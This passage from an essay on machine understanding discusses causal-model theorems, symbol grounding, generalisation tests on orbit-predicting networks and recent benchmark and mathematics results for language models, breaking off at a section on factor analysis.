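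Their proof works by changing the world in known ways and finding the point at which the agent's best decision switches. Suppose an agent has to bet on whether a country has many laureates or few. We tell it that with probability q the Nobel committee will give the country many prizes regardless of merit, and that otherwise a programme will make the country eat a lot of chocolate. If chocolate has no effect, the probability of many laureates is

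q + (1 − q) × 1/4

which reaches 1/2 when q is 1/3. A perfect agent will therefore bet on "few" when q is below 1/3 and on "many" when it is above. If chocolate had the effect that the rival model gives it, the probability would be q + (1 − q) × 1/2, and the agent would bet on "many" for any q above zero. So we can tell from the agent's bets which causal model fits its decisions, without asking it anything about causes.

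Richens and Everitt proved that one can reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that affect an agent's success, including those it never observes, from the best decisions under a large enough set of such changes. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best, the reconstruction is approximate, and its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall. They also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under these changes.

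The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The agent must do well under every mixture of changes to every relevant variable, which no real system has to face. The best decision must depend on the environment, and there must be no exact coincidences in which a cause makes no difference to the agent's expected success. The agent's decision must not affect the environment, which is true of a bet or a diagnosis but not of driving a car. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed this restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what has changed. This makes its task easier, so an agent that does well without being told must have learned at least as much.

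Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. She can't experiment on them to find out what has changed, so to keep making good decisions she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI would need the same information to make decisions as good as hers. Richens and Everitt conclude that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", where understanding means having learned a causal model.

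That is a weak sense of the word. The theorem shows that the agent's decisions contain the information in a causal model, but not that anything inside the agent is organised like one. A huge table like Sloman's, listing the best bet for every possible change, would meet the theorem's conditions. But the table would have to be correct even for changes nobody had tried, and it is hard to see how anyone could fill it in without a causal model.

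### New goals need less causal knowledge than new environments

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result about agents that pursue new goals in an environment whose rules stay the same. If an agent can reliably achieve goals with many steps, one can work out from its choices how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. For a transition with true probability P, the error in the estimate is at most

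√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is how far its success rate falls short of the best possible. Take P = 0.5 and an agent that succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent, so that δ is 0.1. If it can handle goals with 11 steps, the error is at most about 0.24, and with 101 steps it is at most about 0.07. Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action need no such model.

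The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment. Richens and colleagues also ran an experiment that broke another of the proof's assumptions, using a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still recover the world's rules with a low average error.

Combining the two theorems, they conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than achieving new goals. For example, a robot might run a greenhouse where temperature and humidity always change together. To reach any target, it only has to know how each of its actions affects the two, not whether heat changes humidity or humidity changes heat. But if somebody installs a dehumidifier, the robot has to know which affects which to predict the temperature.

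### Can causal reasoning and generalisation come apart?

According to these theorems, a system that makes near-perfect decisions under every change to its environment must have information about what causes what. Defenders of the constitution thesis should therefore not treat causal reasoning and generalisation as wholly independent parts of understanding.

Researchers who study animals already rely on this connection. Torresan and Baltieri describe the trap-tube task, in which an animal uses a stick to push food out of a transparent tube and has to choose the end that keeps the food away from a trap. The few capuchin monkeys that succeeded needed a lot of trial and error. Some chimpanzees chose the correct end almost immediately when the arrangement changed. Many researchers took this as a sign that the chimpanzees understood how the trap worked, though others disagree.

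But the limit applies only to systems that cope with a very wide range of changes. Real systems generalise to some new cases and not others, and many new cases involve no change in what causes what. A model can handle a reworded question without any causal knowledge, and a network can predict new orbits accurately without having learned the law of gravity. So we may learn little about a real system's causal reasoning from a good generalisation score unless the report states what changed between training and testing.

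The theorems also leave open whether a system that decides well can answer questions about causes, or whether one that answers them well can decide well. A chimpanzee that chooses the right end of the tube can't answer a CLadder question. A language model might explain a drug's effects correctly and still recommend the wrong dose for a patient, much as Feynman's students could define Brewster's angle but couldn't use it. A hospital choosing a model should therefore test the model's decisions about patients on a new treatment as well as its answers to questions about the treatment's effects.

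## Grounding, and whether it is a capacity at all

A hospital that tests a model's advice about a new treatment assumes that the model's words are about that treatment. Grounding is the connection that would make this true. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how a machine could have it, and his question became known as the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell his example of a learner who knows no language and tries to pick up Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese words, never to the things they refer to. Harnad thought that the AI programs of his day, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules, were in the same position, with symbols that had meaning only because people interpreted them.

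### What makes 19.6 a number of metres?

The form of EQUATION's equation doesn't specify a unit of distance. Its output of 19.6 for a fall of 2 seconds is in metres because the acceleration it uses, 9.8, is in metres per second per second. If somebody had measured the acceleration in feet and entered 32, the same formula would give 64. LOOK-UP's entry for 2 seconds is in metres because somebody dropped an object, measured the fall in metres and typed in the result.

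The calculation doesn't have to be about falling either. EQUATION multiplies 4.9 by the square of its input. A shop that charges £4.90 per square metre could use a copy of the program to price square carpets. For a carpet with 2-metre sides, it would output 19.6, meaning £19.60.

People use "grounding" for several different connections, and our two systems have only some of them:

| Sense of grounding | What it connects | In LOOK-UP and EQUATION |
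|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Symbols and what the system senses | Missing, since neither has a camera or other sensor |
| Historical | Words and things, through a chain of earlier uses | Present, since "metre" in their output refers to the length people already use it for |
| Functional | An internal state and what it has the function of representing | Arguably present, since designers chose the entries and the 9.8 to match real falls |
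| Cross-modal | One kind of representation and another, such as words and images | Missing, since both handle only numbers |
| Communicative | What one speaker means and what another takes it to mean | Missing, since neither can check whether the user wanted feet |

Harnad's own solution was to tie symbols to sensory representations, such as the shapes that objects project onto the eye. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only ties one representation to another, and leaves open what makes the sensory one about anything. Cross-modal links have the same problem, as does agreement between speakers, which presupposes that the speakers' own thoughts are about something. Coelho Mollo and Millière call a representation's connection to the world itself referential grounding, and only the historical and functional senses offer an account of it.

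### The octopus argument

The best-known argument that language models lack meaning comes from the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In their 2020 thought experiment, two English speakers on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen a coconut, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. The argument runs as follows:

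1. A language model, like the octopus, learns only from the form of language, meaning which words occur with which.
2. What words mean depends on their relation to something outside language, such as objects or what a speaker intends to communicate.
3. Nobody can work out that relation from form alone.
4. So a model trained only on text cannot learn what words mean.

Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would fail if an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, so in their version the islanders may never notice the switch. That protects the argument from a counterexample but makes it a different kind of claim, because it no longer implies that the missing meaning would eventually show in conversation.

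One reply is that the model inherits the reference of its words from the people who wrote its training text, so it doesn't have to work out what the words refer to. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke held that speakers often refer to things through other speakers, without meeting the things themselves. Chen and colleagues give the example of Napoleon, whom we can refer to because our use of his name connects back to him through a community of speakers. A model trained on those speakers' text could be another link in the chain, and the octopus's "coconut" would refer to coconuts in the same way.

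This reply is plausible, but it shows little about understanding. A photocopy of a biography also refers to Napoleon, and the photocopier understands nothing about him. The comparison with people is also imperfect. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. But those people have handled other metals and felt heat, so they can relate a description of uranium to things they have experienced. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a language model's complete dependence on people's contact with the world is a substantial difference.

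Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the second premise. They think meaning comes mainly from conceptual role, the way a concept relates to other concepts. A postage stamp is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. Stamps could be made of clear glass or be larger than a house, so the stamps we have seen don't define the concept. "Perpetual motion machine" also has a meaning, although no such machine could exist. A model might learn these relations from text because human concepts shaped the text, much as an astronomer can learn about gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them.

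Piantadosi and Hill agree that the octopus lacks something, since it couldn't pick out a coconut. They treat reference as one optional part of meaning that matters more for some words than others. On their view, the second premise is false of "justice" and partly true of "coconut", so the octopus would partly understand coconuts.

There are two main objections to this view. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) notes that conceptual role works best for logical words such as "and", because they don't refer to anything, but maintains that even a model's "and" is meaningless. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model's logical words may well have meaning. They object that many different networks of concepts are internally coherent, so something else must settle which one fits our world. The carpet shop illustrates this, because 4.9 times the square of the input plays the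 same role in both programs. If a system also related falls to parachutes and the Moon, its network would no longer fit carpets. Richer networks leave fewer alternatives, but it is debatable whether they ever leave just one.

### How training might connect a model to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model's internal states need a connection to things outside language, but they think training can provide one. The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for this connection. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

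The first condition is not enough. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke doesn't represent fire and can't be mistaken about it. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and natural selection favoured them for doing so. Detecting edges is therefore their function, and one that fires when there is no edge misrepresents what is there.

A language model can meet the first condition because its training text comes from people who perceive and act in the world. Post-training can supply the second. Suppose an internal state helps a model to answer that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and human raters reward accurate answers. Training preserves that state because it leads to answers that are true of Australia. If the model later answers "Sydney", it has misrepresented the world, as well as choosing an unlikely word. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest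 more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough, as when a network trained on board-game moves develops states that track the board.

One weakness is that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If they share a misconception, training will preserve states that match their belief rather than the facts, and it becomes hard to say whether those states have the function of tracking the facts or the belief. Rewards from programs that check answers avoid this problem, but they work best for subjects such as mathematics.

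Wojciech Kryszak, a reader who commented on the blog post, raises another problem. Engineers also tune simple control devices, such as oven thermostats, so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. By the same reasoning, those states would represent the oven's temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, because they explicitly say that a system can represent things without understanding anything. But then even an oven can have functional grounding, so finding it in a language model is little evidence of how much the model understands.

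### What text alone supplies

Researchers can measure how much a model has learned about the physical world from text without settling what makes its words refer. Text evidently contains a good deal of information about how things look. In an experiment described by Coelho Mollo and Millière, GPT-3 saw a few colour names paired with their computer codes, such as 255, 0, 0 for red, and then did well at producing codes for other colours. Other researchers compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images, and found that a simple mathematical mapping could translate between their internal representations.

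Text seems to contain less about how things feel or how we handle them. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words. One of the two sets of human ratings, the Glasgow Norms, came from 829 people. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, report that the models rated the words on 18 features, and that GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images.

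| Features | Number | Examples | Match with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 7 | How pleasant or how concrete the word is | Closest |
| Sensory | 6 | Links with sight, smell or sensations inside the body | Weaker |
| Motor | 5 | Links with movements of the hand or foot | Weakest |

Xu and colleagues found the same order when they checked whether words with similar patterns of ratings from people also had similar patterns of ratings from the models. GPT-4 and Gemini did better than the text-only models on features related to vision, especially how concrete a word is and how easily it calls up an image. This suggests training on images helps, although GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways.

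The simplest explanation is that people learn some things through their bodies and seldom write them down. But a later paper, *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, reports that further training on some of the human sensorimotor ratings substantially improved the match. *Large Language Models Without Grounding* (2026) describes a similar improvement for a different feature, the age at which people learn a word, after training on 2,000 human ratings. Since this training gave no model a body, part of the original gap probably came from missing information, or from the models using the rating scales differently from people. The four models are also several generations old.

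A perfect match wouldn't establish perceptual grounding either. Somebody born without a sense of smell could correctly rate coffee as strongly linked with smell, because other people talk about it that way. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* suggests comparing the representations of text-only systems with those of grounded ones. If researchers find no measurable difference, they have little basis for claiming that grounding matters to their question. This is a sensible rule for questions about what a system can do, but it doesn't settle what the system's words refer to.

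### Cameras and robots

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that giving a model a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. This network would link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick. Yet, like a language model, it would have learned only from records of other people's interactions with the world. The recordings would contain far more information than text, but Coelho Mollo and Millière regard that as a difference of degree.

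Their blog post gives more weight to recent robots. Attaching a language model to a separate system that moves a robot's arms doesn't by itself change what the model's states represent. But models such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series learn from images, language, and the robot's posture and movements together. Training preserves at least some of their internal states because those states help the robot act successfully. If a state misrepresents where a cup is, the robot will miss the cup, whatever a human rater believes. To the extent that these models learn from success rather than by copying recorded movements, they avoid the problem of raters' mistakes.

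### Alex, Alex B. and Twin Earth

If grounding is a capacity, systems that differ in grounding should also differ in what they can reliably do. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that is a counterexample. If its sessions had been with Alex B., a woman similar to its actual patient, Alex, it would have ended up in the same internal state. It would therefore have the same abilities, even though its grounding would be in a different person.

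Suppose Alex B. arrives for a first session and says exactly what Alex would have said. The therapist will respond as it would have to Alex, because its state and its input are the same. No set of questions about the two women could show that it understands one better than the other. But if history determines what its internal states are about, they are about Alex and not Alex B.

Chen and colleagues trace this example to Putnam's Twin Earth. Putnam imagined a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps, which people there also call "water", isn't H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and an exact counterpart on Twin Earth would have used the word "water" the same way and had the same thoughts about it. Putnam concluded that they still referred to different liquids, because each was connected to a different one.

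Grounding in this sense is a relation, like being somebody's cousin. A woman is somebody's cousin because of her family's history, not because of anything she can do, and an exact double of her would not be that person's cousin. A behavioural test can't measure grounding in this sense, because two systems can behave identically and still differ in their grounding.

The relation can still matter. If the shop raises its price to £5 per square metre, the program that prices carpets goes out of date, but the identical program that predicts falls does not. If Alex changes her job, the therapist's records become wrong about her but may still be right about Alex B. The records are also Alex's confidential information. But the relation doesn't affect how well the therapist could help either woman today.

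This is a problem for the constitution thesis, which says that understanding consists of the five capacities and nothing more. If one of the five is a relation to the past rather than a capacity, the thesis is false as it stands. Its defenders could drop historical grounding from the list, but they would then have to say that the therapist understands Alex B. as well as it understands Alex. That isn't absurd, since a clinic would have no reason to give Alex B. a different therapist. Anyone who still thinks the therapist understands only Alex has a reason to reject the thesis.

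### Which kinds of grounding a test can detect

Exact duplicates with different histories are rare outside philosophy, and a system's history usually affects its behaviour. Chen and colleagues point out that training a model on text generated by other models can improve its performance while weakening its connection to the world. When developers repeat this over several generations, the models can deteriorate badly, which ordinary tests would reveal.

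Other senses of grounding correspond to abilities that researchers can test directly:

- **Perceptual:** put a coconut among other fruit and ask the system to pick it out. The octopus would fail.
- **Cross-modal:** ask whether a description matches a picture, or ask the system to follow a path through one.
- **Communicative:** ask how far an object falls without giving a unit, when the answer depends on it, and see whether the system checks which one the user wants.

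A tester can also change what the questions are about and see whether the system's answers change. A system that timed and filmed falling objects would give different answers on the Moon, whereas LOOK-UP would still give the distances for Earth. This test would show whether a system has a working connection to falling objects now, but not where its existing information came from.

Researchers can also investigate the history, but they have to check records rather than question the system. A developer can check which documents, images and human ratings went into training, and a clinic can check whose sessions the therapist recorded. A report on a medical model could therefore give test scores for recognising a tumour in a scan and for asking about an ambiguous symptom, and separately describe what the model was connected to. The doctor with the puzzling case, for instance, would want to know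 whether the model's diagnosis drew on her patient's scan or only on a colleague's description of it.

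## Generalisation, and whether it is a capacity or a sign of the others

Any model the doctor consults has never seen her patient before, so its diagnosis is useful only if it performs well on new cases. How hard that is depends on how the new cases differ from the ones it has seen.

### How a case can be new

For decades, researchers tested generalisation in language systems by splitting their data at random, training a system on one part and testing it on the other. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) report in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* that systems quickly came to pass such tests, with scores on the General Language Understanding Evaluation rising from between 60 and 70 in 2018 to over 90 less than a year later. But systems with excellent scores often failed when the test data came from a different genre or contained longer sentences. Hupkes and colleagues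 reviewed 619 experiments on generalisation and sorted them partly by how the test cases differed from the training cases.

A random split tests new cases of the same kind. Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations of known parts, as when a child who has met red cubes and green balls understands "red ball". Distribution shift has two basic forms. If x is a question and y is its correct answer, the probability of meeting the pair is

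p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

where p(x) is how often the question comes up and p(y | x) is how likely y is to be the right answer to it. In a covariate shift, p(x) changes, so questions that used to be rare become common. In what Hupkes and colleagues call a label shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same question now has a different right answer.

LOOK-UP and EQUATION cope differently with each:

| What is new | Question | LOOK-UP | EQUATION | Correct answer |
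|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another case of the same kind | How far does an object fall in 2.5 seconds? | No answer | 30.6 metres | Slightly less than 30.6 metres |
| A new combination | How far does it fall while a train moving at 20 metres per second covers 40 metres? | No answer | No answer | Slightly less than 19.6 metres |
| Covariate shift | How far does a skydiver fall in 60 seconds? | No answer | 17,640 metres | About 3,000 metres |
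| Label shift | How far does an object fall in 2 seconds, now that we are on the Moon? | Slightly less than 19.6 metres | 19.6 metres | 3.24 metres |

EQUATION's answer for the skydiver implies that she is moving at 588 metres per second by the end, well above the speed of sound. But air resistance grows with her speed until it balances her weight, after which she falls at a steady speed of about 55 metres per second. The formula is a valid abstraction, but it generalises only to falls in which air resistance is small. Nothing in EQUATION represents that condition, so it outputs 17,640 the same way it outputs 19.6.

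### A network that predicts orbits

In the early 17th century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict their positions very accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a neural network that predicts orbits makes the same step from prediction to law.

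They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each next position from the earlier ones. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means a perfect match. A high R² is easy to get when planets move little between observations, but the transformer's average squared error one step ahead was also about 6,000 times smaller than the error from simply repeating the last position.

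A network could predict orbits this well in more than one way, so Vafa and colleagues examined its inductive bias, which is the sort of pattern a learner tends to assume when it has only a few examples. A physicist who saw a handful of forces, for example, would try patterns that involve mass and distance. They trained copies of the network on 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples, whose outputs were a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the network organised orbits by these quantities, it should have made similar predictions for orbits that were alike in them. Often it did not, even when the orbits were very similar, and it also often made similar predictions for very different orbits.

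They also trained the network to output the force on each planet. Given the true forces at 1% of the positions in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. For a larger set of simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law that the network's predictions implied. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

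F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which doesn't even contain the distance. When they instead gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times. The task was therefore possible for a system with the right information.

Networks trained on the board game Othello had a similar gap. Their preferred move was legal more than 99% of the time, but when Vafa and colleagues trained one type of network further to output the board, it got some squares wrong. The incorrect board often allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The network had recovered enough of the board to choose legal moves, which was all its original training had required.

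The researchers also ran a small test on three language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the positions of a planet and ten of the forces on it, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor. These models can all state Newton's law, so they were in much the same position as Feynman's students. The pattern was fairly simple, since for any one planet the force is a constant divided by the square of its distance from the sun. RATIO could find it if it could multiply by powers as well as divide by them. But the test covered only five solar systems, and newer models might do better.

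### Did the network need Newton's law?

Vafa and colleagues largely avoided one possible objection, that the network's training data didn't contain enough information to work out the forces. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so nobody could work out the force on the planet from its positions alone. In the test on our own solar system, they scaled each planet's forces so that its mass made no difference. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula implied by its predictions was still wrong.

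A more serious objection is that the network received positions in a form that didn't show which ones were close together. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own label, so the network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the trained network and found that it had learned only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud of points. A network that can't represent distances accurately has little chance of representing a force that depends on distance.

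Liu and colleagues trained new networks on plain coordinates and varied how many past positions a network could use. They then measured how accurately they could read off various quantities from its internal activity:

| Past positions available | Forces (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 | More accurate |

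A network given 100 past positions came to represent ellipses, as Kepler did, while one given only two came to represent forces, as Newton did. Transformers can therefore learn to represent forces, at least in this simplified setting, where every planet went round the same sun. But the network that represented ellipses predicted better, which strengthens the main conclusion of Vafa and colleagues that accurate predictions don't reveal what a network has learned.

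A network that fails to find Newton's law may still understand something about orbits. Freeborn treats understanding as a matter of degree and uses the same history as an example. The astronomer Tycho Brahe had accurate tables of planetary positions and could estimate the positions in between. Kepler could derive the positions from an ellipse, and Newton could derive the ellipse from a force. On this view, each understood more than the one before, and a network that represents ellipses has reached Kepler's level.

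Newton's law becomes more useful when something disturbs an orbit. If a rocket nudges a planet onto a new path, a network that works out the force from the last two positions can predict that path as soon as it has two positions on it. A network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions will, for some time, use positions from both orbits. Liu and colleagues suspect that only Newtonian networks would cope with truly unfamiliar cases, but they did not test this, and their training data included no disturbed orbits. Their suspicion fits Richens and Everitt's theorem, under which only agents that cope with changes to their environment must have causal knowledge.

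### Easy questions and hard theorems

The leading models of 2026 are much more capable than these small networks, and their results are harder to sum up. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. As Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains, the questions form 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout. The five best models had these results:

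| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Right at least once in four tries within a family | 100% |
| Right four times out of four within a family | 85.8% on average |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score on the last measure, at 92.4%. The least consistent of the 18 models scored 80 percentage points lower when it had to be right every time than when it had to be right at least once.

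The last measure comes closest to testing for a capacity, because a capacity has to be reliable. Occasional slips would explain most of the drop from about 97% to 86%, since a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get four in a row right about 89% of the time. There needn't be any family of questions that the best models can't do, and people make slips on easy questions too. Kelly and colleagues also kept only original questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores would probably be higher on easy questions in general.

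Questions about visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text. The exam provides little evidence about some other capacities, because only 8 of its 544 questions test causal and counterfactual reasoning and none test structural analogies.

Some of the same companies' models have meanwhile produced major results in mathematics. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The month before, OpenAI had released 377 mathematical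 results, most of which its system produced from a single prompt.

Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before, so Claude could not have retrieved the proof from its training data. This is very strong evidence against the view that language models only repeat what they have read. Recall still mattered a great deal. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio observed that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

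It may seem strange that such models can fail to count mugs. One reason is that the mugs are in a picture. Another is that a mathematician with a proof checker can afford many failures. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of finding a valid proof of some step each time it tries. After 100 independent tries, the chance that it has succeeded at least once is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

and Lean will reject the other attempts. Someone who asks a model to count the pills in a photograph usually has no such checker, and needs the first answer to be right. The proofs show the best that a system can do with many attempts, and the exam shows how often it can do something simple without a mistake.

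Freeborn describes some people reacting to this mixture by asking how a system could do so well without genuine understanding, and others by asking how it could fail so badly if it had any. A "yes" or "no" to whether the system understands wouldn't be much use to people who have to rely on it. A pharmacist who read that Claude understands might trust it to count pills, and a mathematician who read that it doesn't might ignore its proofs.

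It helps to ask the question in the form Chen and colleagues recommend, "Does S understand T?" S could be Claude alone, or Claude together with Alpöge, who guided its work for months. T could be prime numbers, the proof or the photograph. Whether Claude understands even its own proof is an open question. The Lean checks established that the code proves the hypothesis, but they don't explain the argument, and mathematicians expect to need years to extract its main ideas. To test Claude's understanding, they could ask it to explain the central idea in a page, say which steps would fail without a certain assumption, or apply the method to a related problem.

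### The argument that generalisation is evidence

All three of those requests are for something new, which is typical of how people test understanding. This suggests that generalisation may not belong on the list of capacities at all:

1. To credit a system with abstraction or causal reasoning, we need evidence that it isn't just retrieving stored answers.
2. That evidence comes largely from its performance on new cases.
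3. There is no such thing as generalising in itself, only generalising at some task.
4. So generalisation is not a fifth capacity beside the others, but the evidence from which we infer them.

The no-free-lunch theorem, which Vafa and colleagues use to motivate their test, supports the third premise. Roughly, the theorem is that no learner does better than any other on average if every possible pattern is equally likely. Suppose a learner has seen the answers to all but two of a set of yes-or-no questions. The remaining two answers can come out in four ways. Whatever the learner guesses, it will get both right in one of the four, one right in two, and neither right in one. On average it gets one out of two, the same as tossing a coin. So a learner that generalises well does so because its inductive bias suits the patterns it happens to meet.

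The real world doesn't contain every possible pattern equally often, so some learners may do well at most of the tasks we care about. That is one argument for keeping generalisation on the list. Another is that models such as GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. The ability to learn new tasks quickly is real and worth testing, but it is narrower than generalisation as defined here, since EQUATION gives good answers for new times without learning anything. It would be clearer to list this ability under its own name.

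The second premise needs more care, because a system might generalise widely without having the capacity we infer, or have the capacity and still generalise badly.

### Wide generalisation from many shortcuts

A fourth system, PATCHWORK, could take LOOK-UP's table and join neighbouring measurements with straight lines. If the measurements came from a skydiver who fell 19 metres in 2 seconds and 42 metres in 3, PATCHWORK would give the halfway point, 30.5 metres, for 2.5 seconds. The true distance would be a little under 30 metres, so this is about as accurate as EQUATION's 30.6. With a measurement every tenth of a second, the errors from joining the points would shrink to about a centimetre.

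PATCHWORK also does well outside the range of its table. If the table ends at 15 seconds with 613 metres, and the skydiver fell 54 metres in the last second, continuing that line to 60 seconds gives

613 + 45 × 54 = 3,043 metres

which is close to the correct answer and far better than EQUATION's 17,640. Yet PATCHWORK has no rule about falling, only a lot of short lines. Anyone who inferred from its scores that it had a better abstraction than EQUATION would be wrong.

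Real networks can have a similar structure. Freeborn explains that a common type of neural network computes a function made of flat pieces joined at their edges. The pieces can be arranged to follow a real pattern, so this structure alone doesn't show that such networks lack understanding. But Freeborn thinks their understanding is often fractured into many fragments that are each reliable in a small area, with few principles connecting them.

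To tell PATCHWORK from EQUATION, a tester needs cases where the two should give different results. Suppose someone takes both to the Moon and gives each one new measurement, a fall of 12.96 metres in 4 seconds. An engineer can use it to work out that g in EQUATION must be 1.62, and EQUATION then gives the right distance for every other time. PATCHWORK has one correct point and no others to join it to. Vafa and colleagues used the same idea when they trained their network on small new datasets. How much new data a system needs when something changes may therefore be better evidence of abstraction than how many familiar questions it can answer.

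### A sound formula that fails in use

EQUATION has the opposite problem. A tester who tested it only on minute-long falls through the air would find it always badly wrong, and might conclude that it had captured nothing about how things fall. Hupkes and colleagues describe a type of study in which researchers reason this way, treating failures to generalise as proof that a model did not learn the task as intended.

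But EQUATION's abstraction is sound, as the tester could confirm with a case where there is almost no air. On the Moon, an object would fall about 0.5 × 1.62 × 60² = 2,916 metres in a minute, which is what EQUATION gives with the Moon's value for g. EQUATION has no representation of when its formula applies, whereas a physicist who knows the formula also knows not to use it for skydivers.

A failure on a new case can therefore mean that the system has no suitable rule, that its rule's conditions don't hold, or that it misapplied the right rule. Many errors in Humanity's First Exam are probably of the last kind, since a model that misreads a picture will miscount the mugs even if it can count well. Testers can separate these explanations by restoring the conditions, as on the Moon, or by describing the picture in words. They can also ask the system whether its rule applies. For the doctor,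 a model that knows a dosing rule for adults is much safer if it can also recognise that the rule doesn't cover newborns.

### Evidence, or part of every capacity?

These examples fit both the original list and the view that generalisation is a sign of the other capacities. PATCHWORK generalises widely without abstraction, and EQUATION has a sound abstraction but generalises less widely, which is what we would expect if generalisation and abstraction were separate capacities. But a sign can also be present without the thing it indicates, or absent when that thing is present. A patient can have a fever without an infection, or an infection without a fever, and doctors still treat fever as evidence of infection. The stronger reason for taking generalisation off the list is that a system can only generalise at something.

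Whether generalisation is only evidence of the other capacities depends on what a capacity is. Dr Decode, who looks for understanding in a system's internal model, treats good answers to new questions only as a sign that the model is there. On an ability-based account, causal reasoning is simply the ability to answer causal questions reliably, including new ones, so generalisation is part of it and only the results of particular tests are evidence. The same is true of abstraction. Even recall requires some generalisation, since a student who can define Brewster's angle only when the question exactly matches the textbook's wording hardly remembers it.

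Generalisation is not a separate item beside the other four on either account. Defenders of the constitution thesis can accept this fairly easily, because they can require each of the remaining capacities to extend to new cases, but they then have to say which new cases count. If they require success in every possible case, nobody has any capacities, since even physicists misjudge some falls. But if success in familiar conditions is enough, PATCHWORK understands falling as well as anyone.

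## Whether the capacities come apart when many models are compared

Separate reports on recall, abstraction and causal reasoning would add little if models that were good at one were always equally good at the others. Researchers can check this by giving many models the same tests and seeing whether those that do well on one also do well on the rest. They usually do, and there are several possible reasons.

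### How factor analysis works

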